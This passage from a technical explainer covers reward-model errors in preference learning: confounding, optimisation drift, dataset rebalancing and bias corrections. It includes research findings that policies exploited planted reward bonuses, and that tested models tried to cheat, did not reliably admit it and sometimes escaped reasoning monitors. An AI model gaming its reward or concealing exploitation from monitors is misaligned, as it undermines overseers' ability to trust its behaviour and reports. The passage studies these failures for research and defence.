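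Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs. The team dated its start to the first training step at which two signals passed set thresholds: the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. They also used an odds ratio to measure how strongly the feature was associated with task success during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that successful responses had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones.

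| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

Within each dataset, exploitation began earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with success. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces the feature along with the behaviour that solves the task. This resembles confounding, but the association is in the policy's own responses rather than in the preference data. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how often the policy produced each feature before training.

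The self-praise bonus hurt performance the most. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. With a bonus for either of the other two exploited features, it still ended slightly above its starting score.

### Tests that tell the cases apart

Developers can check for a fitted error by scoring a fixed set of held-out pairs with no policy involved. If the reward model gives the worse response the higher score, optimisation can't be the cause. A good result is less conclusive, because the pairs may not include the unusual responses that a policy would later learn to produce, and pairs from the same source as the training data can share its confounding, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment showed.

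If the error is present, the next step is to retrain the reward model on rebalanced data of the same size and score the same pairs again. In the hedging example, developers would add comparisons in which the direct answer is correct. If the error disappears, the mix of comparisons caused it, but not necessarily through confounding. In the example where minimising the loss reversed a correctly labelled pair, including that pair eight times also corrected the order. If the error remains, developers may have balanced the wrong feature, or the reward model may be unable to detect what mattered to annotators.

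Developers can test for drift by varying the optimisation pressure. They increase n or β and track quality with a measure not used in the optimisation. If the score rises while quality falls, the policy or the selection is exploiting an error. The test fails if the independent measure shares the reward model's biases, which may happen if both were trained on similar comparisons. It also doesn't distinguish drift from deliberate exploitation, since both can grow with pressure.

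To distinguish reward hacking from these errors, researchers look for signs that the policy knows the intended task. They can ask it whether its plan fits the user's intention, tell it not to exploit the score, or read the reasoning it writes before answering. Each method can miss cases. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, but the models didn't reliably report it when asked and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, so searching for one would miss the other 28%. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, monitors that read the policy's reasoning missed three of the six runs with exploitation. In those three runs, the policy may have drifted into exploitation without planning it.

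A policy's admission isn't conclusive either. When o3 answered "no", it showed that it could recognise the mismatch when asked, but not that this recognition influenced its choice.

### Why the remedies differ

Correcting an error that a reward model learned in training requires changing the preference comparisons, the loss or the reward model itself. Optimising a policy less strongly against the reward model limits how far the policy moves towards the error, but the ranking is still wrong for anyone who uses the scores directly, for example to filter training data.

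Limits on optimisation are more useful against drift. Developers can stop training before independently measured quality falls, or keep the policy closer to its starting model. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the example where agreeing responses had a reward of 1 and correcting responses had a reward of 0, the penalty is 1, which keeps agreement at 30%. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy can exploit the detector's errors too.

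Correcting one bias in the data may do little against deliberate exploitation, because a capable policy can look for another flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which developers fix by changing what they reward, from loosely constrained environments, where they must fix bugs and enforce rules they had left implicit. METR warns against simply penalising every exploit a monitor catches, since this also rewards exploits the monitor can't detect. It suggests using the monitor to find the flaw and then repairing the scoring program.

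## How the choice of comparisons changes the risk

Hollender and Kraiczy identified a way to balance preference data that, for linear rewards, stops a dominated response from ever getting the higher reward. No real dataset meets their conditions exactly, but developers can use them to see which properties of a dataset matter when rebalancing it to remove a fitted error.

### Evenly spread comparisons

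With a linear reward, the difference in reward between two responses depends only on the difference between their embeddings. If one response is at (3, 2) and another is at (1, 1), the difference is (2, 1), and weights of (0.5, 1) give the first response a reward 2 points higher. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore treat each comparison as an arrow from one response to the other. The arrow's direction determines which objectives favour the response at its tip, and its length determines how strongly the comparison can affect the loss.

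This allows a stricter version of Pareto optimality. If every objective increases in some direction, the reward must increase in that direction too, even if the data contain no comparison in that direction.

In the ideal dataset, the arrows point in all directions equally often and all have length 1. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that any weights that minimise the loss on these data satisfy the stricter requirement. The loss must be convex, have a lower limit, never fall as a mistake gets worse, and slope upwards at a tie. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions. At least two objectives must also point in different directions, so that they disagree on some comparisons, which ensures that a best fit exists.

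The proof relies on symmetry. Because the data are distributed the same way in every direction, the loss for one objective depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and the angle between that vector and the objective's own vector. At a fixed length, a smaller angle means a lower loss.

Suppose every objective favours direction x, but the fitted reward falls in that direction. The line perpendicular to x then separates the fitted vector from all the objectives' vectors. Reflecting the fitted vector in that line preserves its length and brings it closer to every objective's vector. This lowers the loss for every objective, so the original weights can't have been the best. (If the fitted reward is flat in direction x, it falls in some nearby direction that every objective also favours.) Hollender and Kraiczy use the same idea but rotate the vector towards x instead of reflecting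 it.

With the Bradley–Terry loss, the best weights on these data point along an average of the objectives' vectors, each scaled to length 1 and weighted by its share of the labels. In the six-response example, where the fit ranked c′ below c although both voters prefer c′, this average is 0.75 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.25 × (−1, 0), or about (0.28, 0.53). Moving from c to c′ changes the embedding by (−0.01, 0.02), so the reward now correctly rises.

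### Where the guarantee stops

Spreading comparisons evenly across directions doesn't remove the risk if the length of the difference between two responses depends on its direction. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for the Bradley–Terry loss, using lengths that trace an ellipse. In a numerical example, one objective has weights (1, 1) and supplies 55% of the labels, while the other has nearly opposite weights, (−1, −0.98), and supplies 45%. They rank few pairs the same way, but both give a slightly higher score to a response that differs from another by (−1, 1.01).

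| Length of the comparisons | Best weights | Change in reward for (−1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in every direction | (0.17, 0.19) | +0.02 |
| From 1 (horizontal) to 2 (vertical) | (0.14, 0.12) | −0.02 |

When preferences on a pair split 55 to 45, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of about 0.2, whatever the pair's length. A longer pair reaches that gap with a smaller weight, so fitting reduces the vertical weight enough to reverse the agreed comparison. Lengths can vary without harm if they vary in the same way in every direction and for every objective.

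Pairwise majority consistency fails even on the ideal data. Suppose one objective has weights (1, 0) and supplies 51% of the labels, while another has weights (0, 1) and supplies 49%. The best Bradley–Terry weights then point along (0.51, 0.49). Majority consistency would require (1, 0), which ignores the second objective entirely. Developers may not want that, so this failure matters less than a failure of Pareto optimality would.

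The lack of any result for finite data is more serious. The theorem assumes a continuous spread of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many sampled comparisons would come close enough. The exact guarantee is unlikely to hold for sampled data. Weights satisfy Pareto optimality in every direction only if they are a sum of the objectives' vectors with no negative multipliers. With three objectives and an embedding of 8,192 numbers, such sums lie in a subspace of at most three dimensions, and random variation in the sample will almost always push the fitted weights slightly outside it. A realistic bound would limit how often, or by how much, the reward reverses a comparison on which all the objectives agree.

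In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hollender and Kraiczy wrote that when data uniformly cover the embedding space, broad classes of losses "in the limit exactly recover the axiomatic guarantees". They called this a recipe for alignment with provable guarantees. In the November 2026 version, they claim only Pareto optimality, require equal lengths as well as even directions, and present the result as a reason to study dataset design. They added the ellipse counterexample after the conference submission, using GPT-6 to complete the proof and then checking it themselves.

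The narrower wording corrects a real error, because covering the space evenly doesn't guarantee suitable comparisons. If responses are spread evenly over a disc, the differences between them have the same mix of lengths in every direction, but if they are spread evenly over a tall rectangle, vertical differences are longer and more common than horizontal ones.

### Applying the result to a dataset

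Developers can give all the differences the same length by dividing each one by its length before calculating the loss. They can then give more weight to comparisons in rare directions. The earlier example with three responses and one voter, where the best fit reversed the correctly labelled pair c and b, shows the effect of both steps. As before, the weight vector must have length 1.

| Treatment of the comparisons | Best weights | c's lead over b |
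|---|---|---|
| None | (0.998, 0.055) | −0.094 |
| Scale each to length 1 | (0.706, 0.708) | +0.0002 |
| Scale each to length 1 and count c over b twice | (0.40, 0.91) | +0.05 |

Scaling corrects the order by only a small margin, because the two comparisons that involve *a* still push the weights in almost the same direction. Counting the third comparison twice brings the weights close to the voter's direction, (0.447, 0.894).

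Scaling treats a tiny difference between two responses like a large difference in the same direction. When annotators are unreliable at comparing similar responses, this gives more influence to labels that are little better than chance.

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest using principal component analysis to find unbalanced directions. It identifies the directions along which the scaled differences vary most. If a few directions account for most of the variation, the comparisons are too concentrated. But an even result doesn't prove that the data are balanced. Suppose all comparisons lie along two perpendicular axes, half on each, so that principal component analysis finds equal variation in every direction. Suppose also that an objective with weights (3, −1) determines 60% of the labels, and one with weights (−1, 3) determines the other 40%. The best Bradley–Terry weights are then (0.41, −0.41).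 A response that differs from another by (1, 1.5) is better on both objectives, yet its reward is 0.20 lower.

Reweighting can't help in directions with no comparisons, and it magnifies labelling mistakes in directions with only a few. Developers then have to collect more data. They could generate many answers to each prompt, compute the embeddings, and ask annotators to judge pairs whose differences point in those directions. But some directions may not correspond to any pair of sensible answers. Developers who train the whole network would also have to repeat this process, because the embedding changes during training.

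### What "evenly spread" means in a learned embedding

Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding has any meaningful standard of evenness for rebalancing data. Such a standard is hard to define because the scale of each coordinate is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves every reward unchanged but changes which sets of comparisons count as evenly spread.

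The choice of comparisons affects how the fitted reward weighs the objectives. Suppose one objective depends only on the first coordinate and another only on the second, and that each accounts for an equal share of the labels. Evenly spread comparisons give the two objectives equal weight. If developers first stretch the second coordinate tenfold and then spread the comparisons evenly, the fitted reward gives the second objective ten times as much weight, measured in the original units. The choice of scale therefore sets the trade-off between the objectives, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either reward, because both satisfy Pareto optimality.

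Another question is how far a guarantee should depend on which comparisons are common in use. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly, a direction that users rarely encounter has as much influence as one that matters in most conversations. For a medical chatbot, ranking responses to medical questions accurately may matter more than ranking strange texts correctly. Even coverage is easier to defend when developers don't know where the reward model will be used, or when a policy will later search for unusual responses that score highly.

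### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give similar answers to the same prompt, so near-copies are a common source of imbalance. As the example with a third response showed, each extra near-copy of one response can change the relative scores of two others. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose that training methods should be robust to approximate clones, meaning that adding a response close enough to an existing one changes every reward by as little as desired. They assume that annotators' own rewards also change only gradually between similar responses.

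They prove that the usual Bradley–Terry fit, with a small penalty on large rewards, fails this requirement. Their alternative weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. It then multiplies the loss on each pair by both responses' weights.

In their illustration, the response space is a square with sides of length 1.

| Response | Weight before the copy | Weight after the copy |
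|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), a near-copy of (1, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The original and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that the original had alone. The increase shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original. When responses are evenly spread, all the weights are equal and the method gives the same rewards as ordinary training.

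Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The same model played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. With ordinary training, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward, but after the team added near-copies of some descriptions, those that mentioned art ranked highest. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed.

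The test used a single prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how often clones cause problems in practice. Their theory also assumes that every pair is compared many times, while each description in the test appeared in only one comparison. The weights depend on what developers take to be the space of all possible responses, which raises the same problem of scale as before.

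If a method is robust to clones, the number of copies doesn't matter, but adding a single distinct response can still change the order of two others. In the example where B overtook A once C joined the data, B would still rank ahead of A under the weighted loss, however many copies of C developers added.

### Which pairs people compare

The rewards can change even if the set of responses stays fixed, because developers also choose which responses to compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss minimises an average mismatch between true and predicted win rates, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If some set of rewards can match every win rate, these weights don't affect the result for pairs in the data. Otherwise, the reward model fits common pairs at the expense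 of rare ones.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives an extreme case. Three equal groups of annotators have the rankings from the earlier cycle example, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The table shows the best-fitting rewards for different choices of which pairs to compare.

| Comparisons in the data | A | B | C |
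|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C compared a tenth as often | 1.03 | 0.52 | 0 |
| A and C never compared | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A and B never compared | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| B and C never compared | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |

Any of the three responses can come first, depending on the choice of comparisons, even though no annotator's preferences change. Pásztor and colleagues write that all annotators prefer A to B and B to C. In their example only a majority holds each preference, but their conclusion still follows. Because the majority preferences form a cycle, no ranking of the three responses is simply correct, and none of them is dominated.

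The choice of comparisons can do harm even when the Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits exactly when, for each prompt, one process generates the preferred responses and another independently generates the rejected ones. Developers can create such data by taking preferred responses from a strong language model and rejected responses from a weak one. The reward for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's.

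Suppose the strong model formats 60% of its answers as lists and the weak model 20%, and format is unrelated to anything else about the answers. Using a list then multiplies a response's odds of being preferred by (0.6/0.2) / (0.4/0.8) = 6, and adds log 6, or 1.79, to its reward. As in the hedging example, the reward model learns to reward a feature because it is more common in the better model's answers, even though no annotator has expressed a liking for it.

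### Filters that create associations

Discarding data can create a misleading association. Suppose half of all responses are helpful, half are harmless, and the two properties are independent. Developers remove the responses that are neither helpful nor harmless because they seem useless for training.

| Response | Share before filtering | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 25% | 33% |
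| Helpful but harmful | 25% | 33% |
| Unhelpful but harmless | 25% | 33% |
| Unhelpful and harmful | 25% | 0% |

All the remaining harmful responses are helpful, but only half of the harmless ones are. The filter alone has lowered the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness from 0 to −0.5, because the two properties have no common cause.

Suppose annotators judge only helpfulness and toss a coin when responses tie. When a harmful response is compared with a harmless one, the harmful one wins outright half the time and ties the other half, so it wins 75% of comparisons. If the reward model can detect harm but not helpfulness, the best fit scores harmful responses log 3, or about 1.10, higher than harmless ones. Without the filter, harmful responses would win 50% of these comparisons and score no higher.

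The scoring error is largest for the type of response the developers removed. An unhelpful, harmful response now scores 1.10 higher than a helpful, harmless one. Keeping some responses that fail on both objectives would prevent this, as would an embedding that fully captured helpfulness.

### Keeping only pairs on which the objectives agree

Some developers filter pairs instead of single responses. *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a pair consistent if the preferred response scores higher on every objective. It reports that in 40% of HelpSteer2 pairs, the preferred response scored no higher than the other on harmlessness. A later version, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), reports that 60% of pairs are inconsistent across helpfulness and harmlessness.

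Their method, Reward Consistency Sampling, builds new pairs. For each prompt, a language model writes more responses, usually eight, and a reward model for each objective scores these and the original two. The method discards every inconsistent pair and keeps the remaining pair with the largest reward gap. The team then trains a policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The results therefore show how the data affect policies, and only indirectly how they would affect a reward model.

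In the main test, the team took a policy already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on UltraFeedback. The harmless rate is the share of answers to dangerous requests that a classifier judged harmless. The helpful win rate is measured against the model before any preference training.

| Training pairs | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
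| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Original pairs, inconsistent only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Original pairs, consistent only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |
| New consistent pairs plus 10% inconsistent | 82.1% | 73.0% |
| New consistent pairs plus 20% inconsistent | 75.0% | 74.3% |

The 2025 version reports an average improvement of 13.37% over the original data in both measures. This figure is the percentage-point rise in the average of the two measures. All of the rise came from harmlessness, while the helpful win rate fell by about one point.

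The 2026 version reports 23.07%, but from a different test, in which the policy learned both objectives at once. The harmless rate rose from 56.2% to 96.3% and the helpful win rate from 71.1% to 77.0%. Most of this gain didn't depend on consistency. Generating new responses and choosing the pair with the largest gap in average reward raised the average of the two measures by 18.4 points, and requiring consistency added the other 4.6.

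Filtering the original pairs was much less successful, because it protected harmlessness but lost most of the improvement in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest that having less data may be responsible, and in the 2025 version they also suggest that the filter discards useful information about helpfulness. The second explanation fits the table better, because training on only the inconsistent pairs also used less data, yet gave a higher helpful win rate than training on all the pairs.

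Consistent pairs have a clear advantage for a reward model because they contain none of the conflicts that limit the length of the weight vector. But the model can't learn from them how to trade one objective for another. A reward that weights helpfulness 100 times as heavily as harmlessness ranks every consistent pair correctly, and so does one that weights them the other way round.

Removing conflicting pairs also makes objectives harder to tell apart. If the score gaps on two objectives are independent and normally distributed, keeping only pairs on which the objectives agree raises the correlation between the gaps from 0 to 0.64. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, a similar increase in correlation lowered accuracy on conflicting pairs by about five points. The consistency test also depends on the reward models that do the scoring. If they share a bias towards long answers,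 a longer but worse response can score higher on every objective.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for removing difficult pairs for a different reason, that their labels are unreliable. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, measured the gap between the scores it gave the two responses in each pair, and had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 matched the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. Policies also did better when their reward models had trained only on pairs with large gaps.

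However, a gap can be small either because two responses are almost identical or because one is much more helpful and the other much more harmless, so that the differences cancel out. Lin and colleagues' filter removes both kinds of pair. With separate ratings for each objective, developers could discard the nearly identical pairs and keep those that trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

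## Whether correcting the data for known biases is enough

Developers who filter or rebalance comparisons usually target particular biases, such as a preference for long answers. These corrections have to be thorough, because a reward model can learn a bias from very few comparisons.

### How little biased data is needed

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every pair containing the format they wanted to study, either bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs whose two responses differed only in that the preferred one had the format. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on different mixtures and tested each on 200 new pairs that also differed only in format.

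| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is up to 7 percentage points. The first rise for bold text could therefore be due to chance, but the first rise for lists is too large for that. A share of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs.

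The design probably gave these pairs an unusually large effect. The responses in each pair differed only in format, so only format could explain the label, and the remaining data had no examples of the format that might have contradicted these pairs. The percentages also measure how often the reward model prefers a format, which can be high even if the difference in reward is tiny.

Small differences still matter once a policy trains on the score, because adding bold text is easier than improving an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, policies trained with DPO used more bold text and lists than their starting model, even when the reward model had seen no examples of either. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score.

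Deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed 57% of the dataset, and average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. A more successful method gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. This almost eliminated the preference for both formats, and accuracy was 85.7%, but the method requires a way to count each format.

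Correcting some biases can leave others in place or make them worse. OffsetBias is a dataset designed to counter several known biases, but not those toward bold text or lists. After further training on it, one reward model preferred bold text less often (77.5% of pairs, down from 95.5%) but lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%).

### A fault that no list of biases would include

Some errors in preference data are unrelated to style. Argilla, which makes software for reviewing datasets, read the highest-scoring responses in UltraFeedback and found that some had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative written critique. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. The same mismatch appeared in the data used to train Zephyr, a widely used open chatbot.

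For its model Notus, Argilla switched to the average of the four objective ratings. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing Notus*, this changed the top-rated response in about 30,000 of 63,000 examples. If 2,000 is close to the full number of examples affected by the fault, the fault can explain only a small part of that change. In most of the other cases, the overall score and the average must have favoured different responses, or one of them must have produced a tie. The model's description on Hugging Face does not establish which score would work better once the fault was repaired.

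Argilla found this fault by comparing the scores with the critiques, which was possible only because UltraFeedback included both. Correcting for length or formatting wouldn't have revealed it.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each, adding the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions in the final pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict served as the standard.

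Four reward models trained on Skywork's preference dataset disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, and lowest for list structure, at about 13%. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually preferred it too. A strong preference for a feature therefore does not by itself show that a reward model is wrong.

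The researchers then looked for the source in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one response used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices in the rewritten pairs, but at −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the data.

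Part of this magnification comes from counting which response the model prefers, regardless of how small the difference in reward is. A reward model that learned the 54.4% preference for jargon exactly would add log(0.544/0.456), or 0.18, to the reward of any response with jargon. If two responses were otherwise equal, this small bonus would make the model prefer the one with jargon 100% of the time. The imbalance may also reflect confounding, since better-informed answers can contain more technical terms.

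To correct the reward models, the team found training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, then used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response unchanged. The team then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
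| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement rose for lists and sycophancy, which the reward models had not overvalued. They had preferred lists about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often. In the new pairs, the targeted feature appears only in the worse response, so training on them teaches the reward model to penalise it even where people like it or don't mind it. Developers who use this method need to name the feature and also check that the reward model overvalues it.

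### Borrowing responses from other prompts

In *RRM* ("robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction that doesn't start from a list of features. They use "context-free artefact" to mean anything about a response that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as its length or use of bold text. If preferred responses are usually longer, a reward model can do well on ordinary comparisons by scoring longer responses higher, whatever the prompt.

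Their method takes each prompt with its two responses and adds four responses written for two other prompts. The six responses form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. The other 14 get labels by rule:

- A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt (8 pairs).
- Two responses written for other prompts tie (6 pairs).

A long, well-formatted answer that won its original comparison now also appears as the loser in a pair with a different question. In the original data, the preferred response was the longer one about 60% of the time, and the added pairs made the lengths much more even. Most of the added pairs are easy, so the team kept only those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2.

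Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest improvement was on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

The team also planted an artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of preferred responses in the training data. When they used the reward models to select the best of 8 or 64 responses, the corrected model selected responses with this phrase less often than the ordinary one did, even though the team had not specified which phrase to correct for.

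Liu and colleagues state that training on the added pairs removes any causal effect of artefacts on the predicted preference. Their proof doesn't rule out a reward model that gives every off-topic response 0 and every on-topic response 10 plus a small bonus for length. This model would fit all the added pairs and still score the longer of two on-topic answers higher. The original comparisons, which remain in the data, would continue to reinforce that bonus. The experiments suggest that real reward models learn something less biased, but the added pairs don't guarantee this.

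The method also can't directly address features that depend on the prompt, such as agreement with a user's false belief. The same sentence may be sycophantic in reply to one question and correct in reply to another.

### Reweighting pairs by their influence

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) kept the existing comparisons and changed how much each one counted. They used RM-Bench to specify the bias they wanted to remove, because a reward model that relies on detail and formatting does well on the benchmark's easy pairs, where the more detailed answer is right, and badly on its hard pairs.

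The method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original data, here 74,508 pairs from Skywork's dataset.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of its parameters. For each training pair, measure how the loss on that pair varies with the loss on the easy, normal and hard test pairs. If versions that fit a training pair better also tend to do better on the hard test pairs, giving that pair more weight should help there.
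3. Calculate the smallest change in weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones. If a pair's weight becomes negative, swap its preferred and rejected responses and use the positive weight.
4. Train a new reward model on the reweighted data.

With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, this had the following effect.

| RM-Bench pairs | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
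| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The gap between easy and hard pairs fell from 45 points to 17, so the reward model relied much less on style. But it didn't get better at judging content, since accuracy fell slightly on normal pairs, where the styles match. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test that the team had also used when choosing its settings, fell by 1.4 points.

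The average also hides a serious drop in accuracy on safety questions that a chatbot should answer, from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy pairs. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. These pairs look like evidence of a length bias, so the method had reduced their average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels on 27% of them. When the team restored these pairs' weights to 1, accuracy fell by 13 points instead of 44, and the improvement on hard pairs remained.

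Setting separate targets for each subject also prevented the collapse. It raised accuracy on hard pairs by 10.2 points, but the drop in the RewardBench 2 score grew to 4.3 points.

Measuring influence took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The resulting weights also raised other Gemma 2 models' accuracy on hard pairs, by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 for the 27-billion one, but a Llama model gained only 2.8 points. Developers need a benchmark on which the bias leads to wrong answers, though they don't have to describe the bias in words or count it. The reweighting can only target what that benchmark measures.

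### Testing whether reasons help

When people give reasons for their preferences, as proposed earlier, developers learn what mattered and don't need to list everything that didn't. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tested its method, ReCouPLe, on simulated robot arms.

In one set of tasks, a robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, so within each task a reward model could use colour in place of size. The preferred recording always showed the robot handling the larger cube, and every comparison came with the reason "the cube is larger". At test time the researchers swapped the colours.

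With two tasks in the training data, accuracy on picking up the larger cube after the swap was 60% without reasons and 82% with the better version of ReCouPLe. Accuracy on placing it rose from 82% to 94%. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, accuracy on picking was still 78%. In the four-task version, however, reasons slightly reduced accuracy on pulling, from 91% to 86%.

The variety of tasks probably contributed. If the larger cube had been red in every comparison, an untrained network might not have been able to tell from the words "the cube is larger" whether they described size or color. A program supplied the reasons, so they were always correct. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the method would work with people's own explanations of why they prefer a chatbot's answer.

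### When a correction moves the problem

A correction can remove the bias it targets and still make the policy worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses its title as the term for cases where suppressing one biased feature leads training to exploit another that correlates with it. The paper's experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) in the response. It compared no penalty with two sizes of penalty, with four training runs for each of the three settings.

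| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the problem. Measured sycophancy didn't change significantly either.

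The mechanism depends on how features vary together in the policy's responses. Suppose the reward is length plus confidence, and both are normally distributed in the starting policy with variance 1. Under the formula for the trained policy given earlier, with β = 1, training raises average confidence by

1 + c × (reward per unit of length),

where c is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy. A correction that removes the reward for length changes the result as follows.

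| Correlation between length and confidence | Rise in confidence before the correction | Rise in confidence after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

In the first row, confidence rises twice as much as before, although the reward for confidence is unchanged. Rewarding length had kept confidence lower, because longer answers were less confident. This is plausible for language models, since hedging makes answers longer.

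The experiment is consistent with this account but doesn't rule out other explanations. A penalty on every token also discourages hedges directly, and it may have led the policy to leave out intermediate reasoning that helped it answer correctly. The experiment also changed the reward during policy training, so it doesn't show that correcting preference data has the same effect. The reward model trained on OffsetBias had a stronger preference for lists, which suggests that something similar can happen when developers change the data.

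*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't rule out this outcome. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test responses, but different starting policies. Any score computed on the test responses is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response. Yet the correction works without side effects in one case, works but causes an unwanted change in another feature in the second, and reduces true quality in the other two. The table above shows that the same correction can raise confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the starting policy.

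A correction can appear to remove a bias when responses to all prompts are pooled, yet leave a bias among responses to the same prompt. In one of the paper's own checks, a published method for removing length bias reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models when the researchers pooled responses to all prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newest models all penalised length after the correction, three of them more strongly than they had originally favoured or penalised it. The same-prompt result is the relevant one because policies choose between responses to the same prompt.

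### Testing several biases on the policy's own responses

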